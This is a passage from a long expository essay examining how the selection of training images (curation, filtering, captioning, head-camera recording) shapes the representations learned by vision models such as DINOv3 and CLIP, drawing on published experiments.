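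Sampling evenly across clusters removes most pictures of a common kind, such as coffee seen from above, and keeps most pictures of a rare kind. Its effect on associations depends on how finely the clusters divide the images. In the 100 scenes of dogs and cats on grass and floors, the odds ratio is 2.67. If each of the four combinations has its own cluster and the developer takes equal numbers from each, the ratio falls to 1, so dogs are no longer associated with grass. If the clusters separate only grass from floors, even sampling makes grass more common but leaves the ratio at 2.67. DINOv3's hierarchy has 200 million clusters at its lowest level, so it must separate many combinations, and even sampling has probably weakened some associations that hold on Instagram and perhaps in the world too.

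Siméoni and colleagues' claim that their method gives balanced coverage of "all visual concepts appearing on the web" seems too strong, because the image pool came from Instagram and the method can only balance concepts that DINOv2 already separates. DINOv2 had learned from 142 million curated web images, so the earlier selection affects the later one. If DINOv2 and DINOv3 had very similar kernels, this would be weak evidence for a structure that every learner must find, because DINOv2 was used to choose DINOv3's data.

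The developers also added images from the Instagram pool that were similar to those in chosen "seed" datasets, to cover subjects that matter for common applications. They included existing research datasets whole, including a collection of street views and ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. One training batch in ten contained only images from ImageNet's best-known version, which has 1,000 categories. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) call the resulting data "human-centric", in contrast to satellite and microscope images.

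Developers select data this way because it improves their models' test scores. In shorter training runs, Siméoni and colleagues compared models trained on the raw pool with models trained on the finished mixture. The mixture raised accuracy at recognizing plant and animal species from 70.1% to 87.0%, and a score for finding other photographs of the same Paris landmark from 63.3 to 85.9. Accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 84.8% to 87.2%, even though the mixture contained ImageNet's own training images. But a developer who keeps whatever data raises the scores is selecting for the subjects that the testers cared about, and other developers who use the same tests will favor the same subjects.

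### Telling datasets apart

If two datasets were random samples of the same visual world, nobody could tell which one a single picture came from. Torralba and Efros (2011) tested this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* with a task they called "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple classifier on hand-designed descriptions of the edges and layout of images from twelve datasets that researchers used at the time. The classifier identified the right dataset far more often than the one time in twelve expected from guessing.

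Those collections were small, and some covered narrow subjects (one was all cars). In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), Liu and He repeated the test with datasets that developers had built to be large and varied. YFCC has 100 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, CC has 12 million image–text pairs from the wider internet, and DataComp has a billion pairs from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages in bulk. Liu and He trained a network on a million images from each dataset and tested it on 10,000 new ones from each. The network named the right dataset for 84.7% of the new images, when guessing would give 33.3%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

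As a control, Liu and He drew three random samples from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell them apart. On new images it did no better than guessing, so the high score in the main test must come from some real difference between the datasets.

They also added LAION, ImageNet and a set of Wikipedia images, and tried all 20 ways of choosing three datasets out of six. Accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%, and was above 80% for all but the four combinations that contain both DataComp and LAION. Both of these datasets take their images from Common Crawl and use CLIP to filter them. We should expect this result if the network detects marks left by the way images are collected and filtered.

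To identify these marks, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, trained a series of classifiers, each on images with a different kind of information removed. On the original images, their classifier reached 82.0% accuracy with shorter training.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects only | 73.2% |
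| Distance of each point from the camera | 73.1% |
| Type of object at each point | 69.8% |
| A paragraph describing the image | 66.1% |
| A sentence describing the image | 63.8% |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| The image with its pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| A list of which ImageNet objects are present | 52.0% |
| The image's average colour | 48.5% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3% |

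The datasets differ in all these respects, including colour, since YFCC's pictures are darker. YFCC has many outdoor scenes and groups of people, and its images contain the widest variety of objects. DataComp has many products and graphics on plain backgrounds, with the fewest kinds of object per image. CC falls in between. Zeng and colleagues attribute much of this to how the images were collected. Flickr users upload personal photographs and landscapes, while web pages are full of advertisements and logos. DataComp's builders kept images that resembled ImageNet's, which tend to show a single object in the middle, and their CLIP filter seems to favour pictures with writing in them.

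A cup would therefore appear at a picnic in YFCC, but on a white background with a price in DataComp. The DataComp picture gives a model hardly any context for learning that cups go with saucers.

### Traces of resizing

These networks need images of one size, so software shrinks or enlarges every picture before training. An enlarged thumbnail is smoother than a shrunken photograph, and the datasets contain different mixtures of sizes, so resizing leaves different traces in each dataset. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that the classifiers rely mainly on these traces and that earlier studies therefore overstated how much the datasets differ in content.

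Three networks that had learned to tell the image datasets YFCC, CC and DataComp apart clearly use image size. Given 1,000 meaningless generated textures at 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. At 640 × 640, a size more typical of CC, they assigned about half to CC. When Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank all images to 112 × 112 pixels and then enlarged them again, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. Shrinking also destroys real detail, so the loss of size cues may not explain the whole drop.

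In another experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank each image, enlarged it to its original size and subtracted one version from the other. Networks trained only on these differences identified the source dataset with 88–89% accuracy, slightly higher than networks trained on the images themselves. They conclude that resizing alone is enough to identify a dataset. This isn't certain, because subtraction leaves the fine detail that shrinking removes. That detail follows the edges of objects, so the differences may still show some of the images' content.

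Saleknia and Sabokrou propose a different measure. They use DINOv2 to turn the images into vectors, group the vectors into three clusters without using dataset labels, and check how well the clusters match the datasets. The match was 47%, compared with 33% by chance. The same procedure reached 82% on CIFAR-10, where the labels are kinds of object. The measure also passed a test for resizing, in which they mixed DataComp images with artificially sharpened copies. Clustering could not separate the two, while a classifier trained on the same vectors was right 77% of the time.

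The criticism weakens the 84.7% figure as a measure of content, but 47% probably understates how much the datasets' content differs. Clustering finds the largest differences among images, for example between people and products. If two datasets had equal shares of both but one showed far more outdoor scenes, three clusters could easily miss that difference. As Saleknia and Sabokrou acknowledge, DINOv2 learned from curated web images and may also miss differences that were rare in them.

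Two earlier results are hard to explain by resizing. In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, a classifier given only machine-written descriptions of the images identified the source dataset about 64–66% of the time. Liu and He trained a network only to tell YFCC, CC and DataComp images apart, then fitted a simple classifier to its vectors. This classifier recognized ImageNet's 1,000 categories with 27.7% accuracy, compared with 6.7% when the network was untrained. Traces of resizing should be little help in recognizing what an image shows. So the datasets do differ in content, though less than the headline figure suggests and more than clustering detects.

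The critics, Saleknia and Sabokrou, agree with Zeng and colleagues about how the datasets differ. Among the images that clustering assigned correctly, 86% of those from CC fitted the theme of people, clothing and interiors, 84% of those from DataComp fitted the commercial theme, and 86% of those from YFCC fitted the outdoor theme. These percentages overstate how well the themes fit, because Saleknia and Sabokrou chose the themes by looking at correctly clustered images.

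### Choosing by picture and choosing by caption

Comparing finished datasets reveals little about which step caused a difference. ImageNet's makers searched the web for each category, then paid people to check the results. To isolate the effect of that check, Shirali and Hardt asked what ImageNet would look like if nobody had looked at the pictures. They searched LAION-400M using only the captions, and kept an image if its caption contained a name of the category and was close enough in meaning to the dictionary definition. The second condition prevents a search for the animal "puma" from returning Puma shoes. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

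Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet. CLIP recognized the categories in both sets about equally well, so LAIONet's images weren't harder in general. But in almost two thirds of the categories, they resembled one another significantly less than ImageNet's did, and the ImageNet models did worst where this gap was largest.

The explanation that Shirali and Hardt offer is causal. Let X be the image, T its text and S the decision to keep it. If the decision depends only on the text, then

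$$P(X \mid T, S = 1) = P(X \mid T),$$

so among images with the same caption, the kept ones look like the rest. Selection can change which captions appear in the dataset, but it cannot favour some pictures over others with the same caption. If someone looks at the image before deciding, the equation no longer has to hold.

Suppose 100 photographs have the caption "a cup". The cup is in full view in 50 of them and half hidden behind a kettle in the other 50. A search by caption is equally likely to keep any of the 100, so on average half of the pictures it keeps are clear views. A human checker might accept 90% of the clear views and 30% of the others. That leaves 45 clear views and 15 obstructed ones, so the cup is in full view in 75% of the remaining photographs.

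Shirali and Hardt tested this account in three ways. First, they used ImageNetV2, a later replica of ImageNet with three versions that differ in how many checkers had accepted each image. Images in the version with the least agreement varied about as much as those in LAIONet, and as agreement rose, the replica became more like ImageNet. Second, they looked at the original Flickr texts, which other researchers had recovered for about a third of ImageNet. Some texts fitted their category so poorly that, on average, at least 5% of the other categories fitted better, so those images were probably not selected by text alone. Third, they matched each recovered text to the LAION image with the closest caption. The resulting collection was more varied than ImageNet in almost 70% of categories. They concede that the recovered texts may be incomplete and that many had no close match in LAION.

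I think the experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the equation suggests, because it measures only what human checking adds to the selection already present. LAION's builders had used CLIP to compare each image with its text, so the images had already affected which examples were available to LAIONet. People also tend to write "cup" when the cup is the subject of the photograph and to leave out the cup beside the pancakes.

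That kind of addition matters for the kernel. ImageNet's makers gave each category roughly the same number of images, which is a preference about single events. Checkers who accept an image of a cup on a table and reject one of a cup behind a kettle are selecting combinations of an object with a view and a background.

In 2019, Andrei Barbu and colleagues built a test set, ObjectNet, to break up such combinations. They asked people to photograph household objects at home and randomly assigned the room, the object's rotation and the camera viewpoint, so a chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. Recognition systems of the time scored roughly 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. More recent models do much better. In the short runs by Siméoni and colleagues, the model trained on the raw Instagram pool scored 70.3% on ObjectNet. Choosing images similar to the seed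 datasets raised this only to 70.7%, while balancing by cluster raised it to 72.3%. On ImageNet, in a test that labels each image by its nearest neighbours, similarity to the seeds did better, with 84.0% against 79.4% for balancing. So curation towards a benchmark can improve results on that benchmark and add almost nothing for objects in unusual positions. But a score of 70% on ObjectNet means that a model can recognize many objects in positions that people seldom photograph.

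### What writers leave out

Writers are more likely to mention a banana's colour when it is green than when it is yellow, while a photograph records the colour either way. This tendency to mention the unusual and omit the obvious is called reporting bias. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme described the problem in 2013 for programs that gather general knowledge by counting statements in text. In their counts, statements that a person was murdered outnumbered statements that a person blinked.

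Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) measured the effect for colour in *The World of an Octopus*. They asked people what colours 521 common objects usually are, then compared the answers with the colours mentioned in text and those predicted by language models. The models' predictions were closer to the text than to people's answers. Models also trained on images were less affected.

The models studied date from 2021 or earlier, and larger ones may well do better. Text contains indirect evidence about the colour of bananas, in descriptions of yellow paint or ripening fruit, much as seasonal words let word vectors recover the circular order of the months. But reporting bias affects every object that has a usual colour, weight or place, so the proof about the months does not apply to it.

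Reporting bias is a problem for the simplest form of the selection view, in which photographs and text agree because the same people chose what to include in both. People choose differently when it comes to details such as colour. Someone photographing pancakes also captures the colour of a nearby cup, but the caption writer leaves it out. Shared habits easily explain why an image model and a language model would both associate cups with breakfast, but they do not explain well any agreement between the models about the usual colours of things.

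Developers then filter the text for quality, often by training a classifier on sources they trust, such as Wikipedia and books, and keeping web pages that resemble them. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues (2022) applied a filter of the kind used for GPT-3 to articles from American high-school newspapers. They found that the filter was more likely to accept articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, and that its scores did not track factual accuracy or literary reputation.

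This kind of filter selects whole documents, so it affects everything their authors write about. If it keeps more documents by prosperous city dwellers, the remaining text will have more cups in cafés and fewer in workplace canteens, and many other details will change along with them. A model cannot easily use the rest of the text to correct for these changes, because the filter has shifted that text in the same direction.

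### From different data to different representations

All the classification tests compare web datasets with one another, so they cannot detect a selection that the datasets share. If YFCC, CC and DataComp all lack images of cups in dark cupboards, a classifier cannot use that absence to tell them apart. Detecting the absence would require a random sample of the visual world, and Goldman and Tsotsos argue that such a sample is usually impossible to draw because nobody can list all the possible images.

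They allow exceptions where a process produces a complete record. All the X-rays one hospital takes in a year can serve as a random sample for that hospital if its X-rays change little from year to year. The warehouse's ceiling camera comes close to this. Its footage includes everything that happens in view, though it is a sample of only that warehouse, not of warehouses in general.

A classifier's accuracy in detecting a selection also does not indicate how much the selection has changed the kernel. In the earlier example of dog and cat scenes, the first collector favoured all grass scenes, which left the association between dogs and grass unchanged, while the second favoured only dogs on grass, which tripled it. Suppose a classifier sees one scene, drawn with equal probability from a collector's data or from the full set of scenes, and has to name the source. The best possible classifier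 is right 63.1% of the time for the first collector and 61.4% for the second, so the selection that did not change the association is slightly easier to detect.

Even a difference in associations might have little effect on a trained network, because the theory describes an ideal learner and real ones generalise. Liu and He offer a hint from a single model. They took a network trained on ImageNet without labels, kept it fixed, and fitted a simple classifier to its vectors for images from YFCC, CC and DataComp. The classifier identified the right dataset 76.2% of the time, so the vectors contain information about where an image came from, though that information could concern its content or how it was resized.

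This leaves open how much three networks would differ if each were trained on only one of the datasets. All three might place cups next to bowls, whether at a picnic or on a white background, and represent the setting separately. Or the network trained on DataComp might group cups with other small products, and the one trained on YFCC might group them with picnic blankets. To find out, someone would have to train the same network on each dataset and compare the kernels.

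## Experiments that change only the training data

If a web model and a warehouse robot represented cups differently, the cause could be their data, size, training method or training time. An experimenter can rule out most of the other causes by training the same network several times with the same objective and number of images, changing only which images it learns from. Any systematic difference in the results then comes from the data, so these experiments are the most direct test of the selection view.

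Training data plausibly shape the representations a model learns. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* compared 224 existing vision models by how well they predict activity in the brain's visual areas. Differences in training images had the largest and most consistent effect, while models with very different architectures and objectives did about equally well once the researchers held other factors constant.

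Even networks trained on the same data differ, because training starts from random numbers. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) retrained CIFAR-10 classifiers that represent each image with only two numbers, as a point on a plane. Trucks were consistently next to cars, but their neighbour on the other side was ships in one run and horses in another, although the two networks performed about equally well. Two numbers are very few, and wider networks agreed more in the paper's tests on artificial data. Still, a difference between networks trained on different data is evidence that the data caused it only if it is larger than the difference between networks trained on the same data.

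### Photographs, satellite images and cells

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of DINOv3 Large from scratch, without labels, on 10 million images each. This version of DINOv3 has 24 layers and 300 million parameters. The first copy was trained on a random sample of DINOv3's curated, human-centred photographs, the second on satellite images, and the third on fluorescence-microscope images of cells, which show structures such as the nucleus in separate channels. No photographer composes a satellite image around a subject, so the second copy's training data lacked most of the choices that go into an ordinary photograph.

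The researchers then compared each network with two sets of brain recordings from people looking at photographs. The first set used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which shows fairly precisely where the brain is active, and came from eight people who each saw 10,000 scenes. The second used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which shows precisely when the brain is active, and came from four people who saw 22,500 pictures of 1,800 kinds of object.

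Their main measure, the encoding score, depends on a linear formula that predicts brain activity from the network's numbers. If X holds the network's numbers for each image and Y holds the brain's responses, the formula's weights W are those that minimise

$$\lVert Y - XW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2,$$

where the second term penalises large weights so that the formula doesn't simply fit noise. Raugel and colleagues used the formula to predict responses to images they had held back, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real responses. They added two scores for the order of processing. The spatial score is high if early layers best predict regions close to V1, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see, and later layers best predict regions farther away. The temporal score is high if early layers best predict the earliest responses and later layers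 the later ones.

All three networks improved on all three measures during training. Even the network trained on images of cells got better at predicting how people's brains respond to photographs, which supports the structure view. Raugel and colleagues suggest that the networks learned visual features common to all three kinds of image. But at the end of training, the human-centred network scored highest on every measure (p < 0.001).

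The human-centred network predicted activity better than the other two did at both ends of the visual system, in V1 (p < 0.001) and in Brodmann area 45 (p < 0.001), a prefrontal region that responds to much more than vision. The 2025 preprint by Raugel and colleagues reports the same pattern for another prefrontal region, the anterior inferior frontal sulcus. So we can't simply say that early vision is universal and late vision depends on the data.

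The size of the advantage matters more than its p-value, but the paper shows the scores by image type only as plots. Its other results give a sense of scale. The full DINOv3 model's average score across the brain rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 afterwards. Among the versions trained on 1.7 billion photographs, Small reached 0.096 and Giant 0.107, and that difference of 0.011 was also significant at p < 0.001. The fMRI tests may also provide little evidence about other people, because they presumably counted something more numerous than the eight participants, such as points in the brain. With only eight participants, a two-sided Wilcoxon test, the kind the paper describes, cannot give a p-value below 2/2⁸, or about 0.008.

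A bigger difficulty is that everyone in the scanner was looking at photographs. The human-centred network had trained on similar pictures, while the satellite network had probably never seen a face or a chair. Its lower score could mean that human-centred data produce more brain-like representations, or just that any network represents familiar kinds of image better. Raugel and colleagues acknowledge this and propose recording people's brains while they look at other kinds of images. The two explanations predict different winners:

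| What people look at | Best network if human-centred data are generally more brain-like | Best network if familiarity with the images decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | Human-centred | Human-centred |
| Satellite images | Human-centred | Satellite |
| Cells | Human-centred | Cell |

Only the first row has been filled in. It isn't obvious how the second would turn out, because web training carries over well to satellite images in practice. Siméoni and colleagues kept a satellite-trained and a web-trained DINOv3 fixed, each with 7 billion adjustable numbers, and tested them on 15 tasks such as classifying satellite images and outlining what they show. Between them, the two models set new records on 12 of the tasks, and the developers call the web model "very competitive". These results measure only accuracy, so the two models could still arrange the images differently.

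The brain scores also can't establish that machines converge, because they compare each network with the brain and not with the other networks. If two networks each predict activity at the same point in the brain with a correlation of 0.45, the full DINOv3 model's score at its best point, their predictions could correlate with each other at anything between −0.6 and 1. The linear formula also stretches and recombines a network's numbers freely, so networks with different nearest neighbours can get the same score. In the survey of 224 models, many predicted the brain equally well despite clear differences in their representations.

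### Sharing pictures and sharing a source

Developers often train on the same web pages, and this alone might make their models' representations similar. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* by controlling how much two training sets overlap. They drew two sets of equal size from a labelled dataset, so that a proportion α of the images in each class appeared in both. For example, if each set had 1,000 pictures of cats and α was 0.3, the two sets would share 300 of those pictures. They then trained two networks of the same design, one on each set, and compared their representations with CKA. For each dataset, they repeated this with ten pairs of image networks or six pairs of language models.

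Li and colleagues tested image classifiers trained on three collections of small photographs, a variational autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them), and small language models trained on Shakespeare or on simple stories. CKA rose steadily as α went from 0 to 1, both on new inputs of the familiar type and on unfamiliar ones (handwritten digits and house numbers for the image networks, Wikipedia text for the language models). Only the autoencoder had some results that did not follow this trend, and Li and colleagues guess that it was too small to learn rich representations.

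The experiment varies how many individual pictures the networks share, so it doesn't directly test the selection view, though the result may look like support for it. Even when α is 0 and the two sets have no picture in common, both are random draws from the same collection. The same people took and chose the pictures, so the selection rate s(a, b) in the formula for PMI is identical for the two sets.

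The distinction between shared pictures and a shared source matters more as datasets grow. Two small samples from one source differ by chance, and sharing pictures removes some of that difference. Two samples of a billion pictures from that source would contain dogs on grass in almost exactly the same proportion even if they shared no pictures. Overlap between web datasets may therefore explain less of the agreement between large models than these experiments suggest, while a common source could explain just as much. Testing the selection view would require two datasets that share no pictures and differ in their associations, for example because one collector favours dogs on grass.

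Li and colleagues also varied how many classes the two training sets shared. Agreement usually rose with the number of shared classes, but it fell when classifiers trained on the two collections with the most classes were tested on familiar kinds of image. They point out that the vectors covered a wider range at high overlap, which would produce larger differences. This explanation is doubtful because CKA ignores overall scale. The drop may instead come from the test, which seems to have used only images from shared classes. If so, the test covered a quarter as many classes at an overlap of α = 0.2 as at α = 0.8.

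In their most informative experiment, Li and colleagues kept the images identical and changed only the labels. Each image showed a digit and a geometric shape in some colour. When one network learned to name shapes and the other digits, their representations agreed less than when both learned to name shape, digit and colour together. Different labels alone can therefore lead networks to learn different representations from the same images. People choose labels as well as images, and if an experiment changes both at once, we can't tell which mattered.

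The paper also reports the mutual information between the degree of overlap and CKA. It is 0.360 for shared data, 0.566 for shared labels and 0.747 for both. These figures can't be used to rank the causes, because they come from different datasets with different numbers of overlap levels, and because they measure how predictable the agreement is rather than how much it increases.

### Which of two associated features a network learns

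Selection often causes two features to appear together. If a shop photographs only its red cups from above, colour and viewpoint will be correlated in its pictures. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied how such correlations affect networks, using artificial images in which they could set the strength of each correlation. Every image showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten colours, with one of ten textures. They used AlexNet and ResNet-50, which were standard network designs at the time.

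Hermann and Lampinen tested what a network represented by freezing it and training a linear classifier to identify colour, shape or texture from its activations. The classifier did better than chance even when the network was untrained. Colour was the easiest to identify, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on images where colour and shape each perfectly predicted the correct label. After training, the classifier could identify colour almost perfectly, but shape much less well. In some layers of AlexNet, shape was even harder to identify than before training. When shape and texture were the two predictive features, shape was easier to identify. In each case the two features predicted the label equally well, so the outcome depended on which one was easier for that kind of network to extract.

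They also trained networks to recognize one feature while a second feature matched it in anywhere from 10% of images (no association) to 90%. The second feature's readability hardly changed until the association was very strong, and it mostly stayed below the level in an untrained network. The theory of ideal learners suggests a steadier rise, because in that theory any change in an association changes the kernel. A selection that doubles or triples some association might therefore have little effect on a real network. But these networks were trained with labels, and one feature always gave the right answer, so they didn't need the other. A network that learns from unlabelled images has to use whatever associations it finds, and is probably more sensitive to them.

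A network can also rely more on an easy clue than on a hard one that is more reliable. In a separate experiment with lists of zeros and ones, the hard clue was right 90% of the time, but using it required combining inputs in a nonlinear way, while the easy clue required only a weighted sum. When the easy clue was right 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard one.

The sensor also affects which clue is easy to learn. If heavy boxes in a warehouse were usually brown, a network trained on camera images could rely on colour, while one trained on gripper readings could rely on weight, even though both learned from the same boxes.

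These experiments also revealed a problem with similarity scores. Hermann and Lampinen compared networks by correlating their tables of dissimilarities between images. Two networks trained to recognize shape scored 0.624, two trained to recognize texture scored 0.408, and two untrained networks scored 0.619. So networks can score about 0.6 without learning anything. Networks trained on different features also resembled untrained networks more than they resembled each other. In the experiment with zeros and ones, a network trained to report both clues looked almost the same, by this measure, as one trained on the easy clue alone. Two models can therefore get a high score because they share the easy features, even if they differ on the hard ones.

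### Changing the source or the filter of web data

OpenAI's CLIP, introduced in 2021, handled unfamiliar test images far better than earlier networks. Networks trained on ImageNet typically lost 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, the later replica of ImageNet, while CLIP lost only 6. CLIP differed from its predecessors in several ways, including its 400 million training images, their source, their captions and a contrastive objective. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues set out to separate the effects of these differences in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022).

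The measure was effective robustness, which is a network's accuracy on the unfamiliar test minus the accuracy that ImageNet-trained networks with the same ImageNet accuracy usually reach on that test. If networks with 76% on ImageNet usually get 64% on the replica, and a new one with 76% gets 70%, its effective robustness is 6 points. The subtraction prevents a network from looking robust merely because it is more accurate overall.

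To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. They trained the same kind of image network on these pictures twice, once with the text and once with ordinary labels. The captions added no effective robustness. They then trained a network without any text on about 15 million Flickr pictures from YFCC. Afterwards, they taught it ImageNet's categories using the 1.7 million pictures whose title or description named exactly one category.

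| Training on the same YFCC pictures | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on unfamiliar tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With full captions, as in CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Without text, then simple category matching | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two networks had similar effective robustness, and networks trained on YFCC were consistently more robust than those trained on ImageNet. Contrastive objectives gave little or no robustness when the training images came from ImageNet. Earlier studies had already found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness, so dataset size cannot explain the difference. Fang and colleagues conclude that the more diverse training images were the main cause.

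This fits what we know about how ImageNet's makers chose its pictures. Their checkers preferred clear views, so the networks saw few objects partly hidden behind others. Flickr users also have preferences, but less uniform ones. However, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still calls the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question, although it agrees that comparisons must control for the training data.

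Robustness depends on only part of the kernel. To recognize a half-hidden cup, a network must represent it as closer to other cups than to anything else. It doesn't matter whether cups are closer to bowls or to tins. The experiments therefore suggest that the choice of images affects how well a network groups different views of one kind of object, but they don't show how it arranges different kinds relative to each other.

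Filtering captions by language can also affect whose objects a network recognizes. Developers of image–text models often keep only pictures with English captions. *No Filter* (2024) compared models trained on such data with models trained on captions in all languages, either in the original or translated into English. The English-only models did better on the standard benchmarks ImageNet and COCO, but the models trained on all languages did better on all four tests of cultural and geographical diversity. On one of these tests, Dollar Street, which uses photographs of everyday objects in homes with very different incomes, the English-only filter hurt performance most on objects from low-income and non-Western households.

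The translated data serve as a control because the models trained on them also learned from English text. Their advantage must therefore come from the pictures and what people wrote about them, not from the language itself. Developers who chose a filter by its ImageNet score would all choose English only, and some of the agreement between their models would come from shared gaps in what they learned. *No Filter* measures accuracy, so we can only guess how much agreement a filter adds in this way.

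Two studies that varied the image categories come closer to measuring representations. In *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2021) built ecoset, which has 1.5 million images in 565 categories. They chose the categories by how often people use their names and how concrete people find those names, so ecoset reflects what matters to people better than ImageNet does. They report that networks trained on ecoset model higher-level human vision better than networks trained on ImageNet. Since the two datasets differ in their images, categories and labels, the labels alone could explain the improvement.

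*A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* describes ecoset's advantage in matching the brain as only slight. It compared two copies of AlexNet, one trained on ecoset and one on ImageNet, using pictures that included animals and objects shaped like animals. The two networks' tables of similarities looked strikingly alike. This is the direct comparison of kernels that the robustness and filter studies lack, and it favours the structure view. But the likeness was judged by eye, and the pictures were meant to test one broad distinction, so the networks could represent animal appearance in the same way and still differ on cups and saucers. Both networks were also trained on photographs that people took and chose.

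### Early layers, late layers and what survives

The first layers of a vision network respond to simple patterns such as edges, and the later ones to whole objects and scenes. The early layers seem to depend less on the training data, though some of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compared networks trained with different labels, and found that training clearly affected how well they matched the brain's higher visual areas but had little effect on how well they matched the early ones. In macaque V1, an early area, an untrained network was the best match. So when networks trained on different data all resemble early vision, the reason may be their design rather than anything they learned about the physical world.

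In late layers, by contrast, the object representations that models share are mostly learned, so the choice of training data could affect them. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared 162 trained models with untrained ones. The untrained models shared some structure because they were processing the same pictures, but it differed strongly from the structure that trained models share. Untrained models predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area in macaques, with a correlation of 0.162, compared with 0.355 for trained models. They predicted people's similarity judgements 35.2% of the time, compared with 43.8% for trained models and 33.3% for guessing.

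The type of network may partly explain why Raugel and colleagues, by contrast, found that human-centred images improved the match even in V1. AlexNet applies small local filters across the whole image from the start, and cells in V1 also respond to small patches. DINOv3 is a transformer, a design with less of this local structure built in, so it has more to learn. Raugel and colleagues found that untrained networks of different designs varied widely in their brain scores and that training brought the scores closer together.

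DINOv3 also learned the early features quickly. Across brain regions, the training time needed to reach half the final score correlated at 0.91 with distance from V1. Larger versions of the model mainly improved the match with late regions. Raugel and colleagues conclude from the networks trained on satellite and cell images that simple statistics common to many environments are enough for early representations to begin forming. The remaining advantage of photographs in V1 probably comes from their colours and textures, since the kinds of objects they show should matter little there. Raugel and colleagues leave open how much of the overall advantage comes from such simple properties and how much from the objects in the pictures.

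If DINOv3 Large were trained on footage from the warehouse's ceiling camera, its early layers would probably come to resemble those of the web model. It might well also separate broad categories such as living things and objects, if both appeared often enough in the footage. The data would have more influence on which of two associated features the model used, whether it recognized a cup from an unusual side, and how it treated objects that rarely appeared. It is harder to predict whether the model would still place cups closer to bowls than to cartons, because almost none of these experiments compares the close neighbours of individual objects. Someone could start by running the three networks of Raugel and colleagues on the same photographs, satellite images and images of cells, and calculating mutual nearest-neighbour scores layer by layer. Training each network a second time would show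 how much two runs on the same data differ.

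## Models trained on head-camera and robot video

A camera on a toddler's headband records whatever is in front of the toddler. Nobody frames the view, waits for a better moment or decides afterwards whether to post the picture. Models trained on such video are therefore a test of the warehouse robot's case, though only a partial one, because the sensor is still an ordinary camera and people furnished the rooms. The video comes closer than satellite images or pictures of cells to changing only how images are selected, because it shows the same kinds of objects as web photographs, such as cups and bowls.

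### What a head camera records

Much of this research uses SAYCam, a set of recordings from three children who wore a camera for an hour or two a week between the ages of 6 and 31 months. The recordings include 194 hours from the child known as S, 141 from A and 137 from Y (Orhan and Lake, 2023, *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*). If S was awake for 12 hours a day, the camera recorded about 2% of S's waking hours over that period.

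The pictures are small (640 × 480 pixels), often blurred by movement, and poor in dim light. The frame also misses a good deal, though a newer camera with a taller field of view is more likely to capture an object that someone mentions, according to *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025). *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) cites an earlier collection of 143 hours in which infants' views shifted from faces to hands as they got older.

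The footage is very repetitive, since a family owns only a few cups and the child sees them at every meal. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) draws on 87 mealtimes from a collection that 100 infants recorded at home, and argues that seeing the same objects repeatedly helps a learner generalise from little data. But the views vary a lot. In *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views*, Tsutsui and Crandall (2021) recorded children and parents playing with 24 toys, and found that the children's views of the toys they attended to were more diverse than the adults' views.

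Web photographs and head-camera video therefore vary in different ways. ImageNet has about a thousand photographs per category, mostly of different objects in clear view. A child's camera might record the same four cups from above, from below, behind a hand and half out of the frame. The photographs provide plenty of evidence that different cups belong to the same category, while the video mostly provides evidence that different views show the same cup. A network could learn to group different cups well but recognize one cup from different views badly, or the reverse.

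### Models trained on children's recordings

Orhan and Lake trained networks from scratch on SAYCam, using five frames per second and no labels. Their best method was DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2 and DINOv3. It makes altered copies of each image, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and trains the network to produce similar vectors for the copies. They froze each trained network and tested it on nine tasks, mostly by training a simple classifier on its vectors.

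For comparison, they trained the same network design with the same method on ImageNet, on random subsets of ImageNet, and on 200-hour samples from two other video collections. Kinetics contains YouTube clips of people doing things, typically under ten seconds long, and Ego4D contains long recordings from adults' head cameras. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the score of the network trained on all of ImageNet.

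| Training data | Relative score |
| --- | --- |
| All of ImageNet (1.28 million photographs) | 100 |
| Kinetics, 200 hours | 74.5 |
| All three children, 472 hours | 70.2 |
| Child S, 194 hours | 69.7 |
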